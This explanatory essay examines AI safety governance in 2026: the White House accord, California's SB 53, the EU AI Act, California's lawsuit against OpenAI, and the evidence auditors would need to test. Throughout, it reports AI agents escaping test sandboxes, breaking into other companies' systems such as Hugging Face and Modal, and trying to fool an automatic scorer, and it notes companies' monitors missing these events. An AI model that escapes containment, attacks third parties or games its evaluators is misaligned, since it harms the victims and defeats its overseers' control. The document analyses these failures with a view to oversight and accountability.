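On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models, including for unintended break-ins to other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent committee of the board receives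 both sets of findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The signed text gave no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The promise about the board committee is softer than the others, as the companies "will aim to" have it meet by that date, in the wording quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

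All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, and Stan adds that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors are also due up to a month before the standards they might audit against. A company could meet every deadline by hiring an auditor, publishing a roadmap and adopting an undemanding standard of its own. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which may lead to stricter requirements later.

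Still, the Accord addresses the right problem. In June, for example, OpenAI had a sandbox, a monitor and an on-call team that didn't work together, and a team assigned to check this might have noticed. But Amazon, Cline, Aqua Security, LiteLLM, Replit and Railway did not sign the Accord.

### Binding duties in California and Europe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to large developers, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased models and incident response. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

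The EU AI Act places similar duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce that risk, keep the model and its infrastructure secure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, specifies the reporting deadline in days. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the start of enforcement as 2 August 2026, which was after the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the terms of SB 53 as enacted in 2025 and of the code as published in July 2025.

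| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; the strictest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Those with systemic-risk models, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What they must report | Certain incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights; the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
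| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 sets a high bar for a reportable incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception counts only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the agents mostly tried to fool an automatic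 scorer, so it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report the attack to California. xAI's leaked key and unreviewed prompt changes would fall well below the bar.

The duty to follow a published framework could cover more of these everyday failures, because a company can violate it without anyone being hurt. For example, if a company promises in its framework that staff will investigate every escape from a sandbox, failing to investigate one is a violation. But the company writes the framework itself, so it can keep its promises vague enough that they are hard to break.

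Reporting deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors badly has a later deadline. The agents broke into an application on Modal on 9 July, but OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. Under the code's five-day limit, a report on 25 July would have been on time, 16 days after the break-in at Modal. Only the separate duties to assess risks and keep systems secure give a company a legal reason to look for incidents.

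The attacked company often has the clearer legal duty. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* concludes that data-protection rules on breach notification apply to a victim such as Hugging Face exactly as they do after a human attack, but the law is less settled on who is responsible for the agent's acts.

Staff who see a control failing may be the best source of early information. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on the company's response to a report. But the protection covers only employees who work on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an infrastructure engineer who finds an old administrator key may not qualify. It also covers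 only disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers partly concerned communication with METR, which is not on that list, so this part of SB 53 would offer little help in a similar case, although other employment laws might.

The EU has built a wider reporting channel, an online tool that Help Net Security says lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff report a provider anonymously, follow the case and answer questions. Outsiders have fewer options. The AI Office's general complaints form doesn't accept complaints about the duties on general-purpose models, and only companies that build their own systems on the model can use the separate route for such complaints. A victim that doesn't use the model would have to approach the regulator informally.

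### Models that nobody has released

European law may not cover the models that caused the most trouble in 2026. The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and its definition of such a model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release to the market. A model that a company is still testing internally therefore seems to fall outside the rules, including the one on reporting serious incidents.

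The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes tests that a company plans to run outside the laboratory. OpenAI planned no such test, so applying the phrase to an agent on the open internet would be a strained reading. No court has yet ruled on whether the Act covers such incidents. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, experts consider it inapplicable, but a Commission official told Euronews that it can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The official's view makes practical sense, since the harm to people is the same whether or not the developer has started selling the agent.

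Legal commentators disagree even about the best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that OpenAI had a duty to report it. It could matter whether OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents, in Europe. If so, the Act's duties applied to at least one of the models involved. An attack by unreleased models alone would lack that link to the Act.

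Despite this gap, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before going public, its officials said, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission later judged the companies' voluntary information insufficient and requested details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, but it has not found a breach.

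But both companies disclosed incidents that were already public or soon would be. Break-ins that the victim never notices are a harder case. Google did not disclose its Gemini model's intrusions until a newspaper called, and a company in that position could interpret the exemption in its own favour. SB 53 partly avoids the problem by requiring large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but it still sets a high bar for which incidents they must report.

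### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. No court has tested his allegations. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main accusations. The first is that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The second is that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies.

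California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had not disclosed about two-thirds of the incidents. The definitions may differ, however, and "lost control" could cover anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to an attack on another company. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the higher figure counts cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

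California can't easily settle the question because OpenAI has allegedly refused to describe all the incidents in detail. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to.

California relies on two laws that predate modern AI. One of them, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state applies it both to OpenAI's statements about safety and to its agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove, since a court can compare the company's public statements with its internal records. However, lawsuits over precise safety promises could lead companies to make vaguer ones.

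The other claim is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The known victims so far are particular organisations, so California points to the danger for anyone who depends on a connected computer. It argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could answer that such tests benefit the public by helping to show which safeguards a model needs, but that would not justify restarting them on 7 July with the same kind of server.

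California wants court orders that stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, along with restitution, any profits from the misconduct, and civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which would hardly trouble a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every customer who relied on a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum. The court orders matter more in either case, because they could make particular controls compulsory and let a judge punish OpenAI for neglecting them.

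In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also points to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. The reply is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models. But it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI made misleading promises, or the warnings that OpenAI's own staff received. It is stronger as a criticism of the remedy, because an order against one company would leave its competitors free to carry on as before.

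Another lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), does target the competitors. Four non-profit groups filed it in the same court system four days earlier, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and that a court must stop them. Their request goes far beyond neglected reviews and credentials, and a judge may find it harder to grant than an order about monitoring. The groups cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, the threat of paying compensation does little to deter the worst outcomes, since no company could pay in full.

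Lawsuits take years, and OpenAI will probably have replaced both the models and the test environment by the time a judge rules. A civil case could produce evidence sooner, because the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. That evidence might show why responders let the test continue on 27 June, though a settlement could keep much of it private.

### LiteLLM's certificates

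Most of these rules don't cover smaller companies such as LiteLLM. Outside pressure on these companies comes mainly from customers, who often ask for a security certificate before they buy. LiteLLM was advertising two when attackers altered its package in March 2026. One was SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period (a Type 1 report covers only their design at one date). The other was ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

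On 26 March, two days after the attack, TechCrunch reported that the compliance startup Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work, according to TechInformed. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called deepdelver, apparently speaking for several customers, had already alleged that customers became "compliant" by adopting ready-made policies and clicking "save" on pre-filled forms, and that Delve drafted the auditors' assessments in advance. Delve's founder denied the allegations and offered all customers free retesting and new audits, Digital Today reported.

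LiteLLM left Delve within a week of the attack. Its chief executive announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* (Dholakia) that it would seek both certificates again through another company, Vanta, and was looking for independent auditors. Nobody has shown that LiteLLM's original certificates were false, or that a better audit would have prevented the attack. An honest auditor might even have been reassured to find a security scanner in the publishing pipeline, and would have seen the danger only by asking which credentials the scanner could read.

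The master key that LiteLLM exposed in May is a clearer example of how an audit can miss a failure. Staff had flagged the key for revocation, so an auditor reading their records might have concluded that the process worked, even though the key still gave access to the platform. LiteLLM's undated notice, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, announces that the new audit is complete but doesn't give the months it covered, so it isn't clear whether the auditors had a chance to find the key before the attacker did in October.

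### What an auditor would have to test

A Type 2 audit is supposed to examine practice as well as policy, but its value depends on what the auditor samples and who supplies the list to sample from. Three kinds of evidence would have exposed many of the failures at Cline, LiteLLM, OpenAI and the others.

The merge log records who wrote, approved and merged each change. A computer can check every entry, so the auditor has little reason to sample. The auditor also needs the history of the merge settings, because a rule that is on during the visit may have been off when it was needed, as one was for ten seconds at Bashi AI. To find out whether reviewers read the changes, the auditor could ask a few of them to explain what they approved, or have the company plant faults for them to catch.

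Replaced credentials need to be tested by trying to use them. Suppose a company has replaced 500 credentials and 10 of the old ones still work. An auditor who tries 25 of the old ones at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that works. Trying 150 raises the chance to about 97%, but would find only three of the ten on average. The company should therefore use a script to test all 500 and keep the results for the auditor to spot-check. If staff have deleted the old secrets, the auditor can instead create a few test credentials, ask staff to revoke them, and see whether they stop working.

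An auditor can't rely on the company's inventory of credentials. Cline's staff trusted a page that showed no active tokens, and Grafana Labs rotated every credential it knew about. The auditor has to build a separate list by scanning machines, code and pipelines, then compare it with the company's. The credentials that appear only on the auditor's list matter most, because probably nobody has rotated them.

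Response drills, such as a false alert on a Sunday, test whether people act in time. The auditor should choose the date without telling the on-call staff. The company's own limit, such as OpenAI's 30 minutes, is a reasonable standard. One successful drill proves little, because a team that responds late half the time has a 50% chance of passing it. The same team would pass four in a row only about 6% of the time. The auditor should also send a realistic vulnerability report to the company's advertised security address. This test would have revealed within days that Cline wasn't answering reports.

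Testing of this kind costs more than reading policies, and the auditor needs access to sensitive systems, which makes the auditor another target for attackers. The company also still pays for the audit, and it can narrow the scope, as OpenAI did with METR. The Accord would be much stronger if its signatories published what their auditors tested and what the company refused to let them test.

An auditor who reports a live credential should test it again before anyone marks the problem as solved. Finding an exposed key does not disable it, and LiteLLM's staff had found theirs too.
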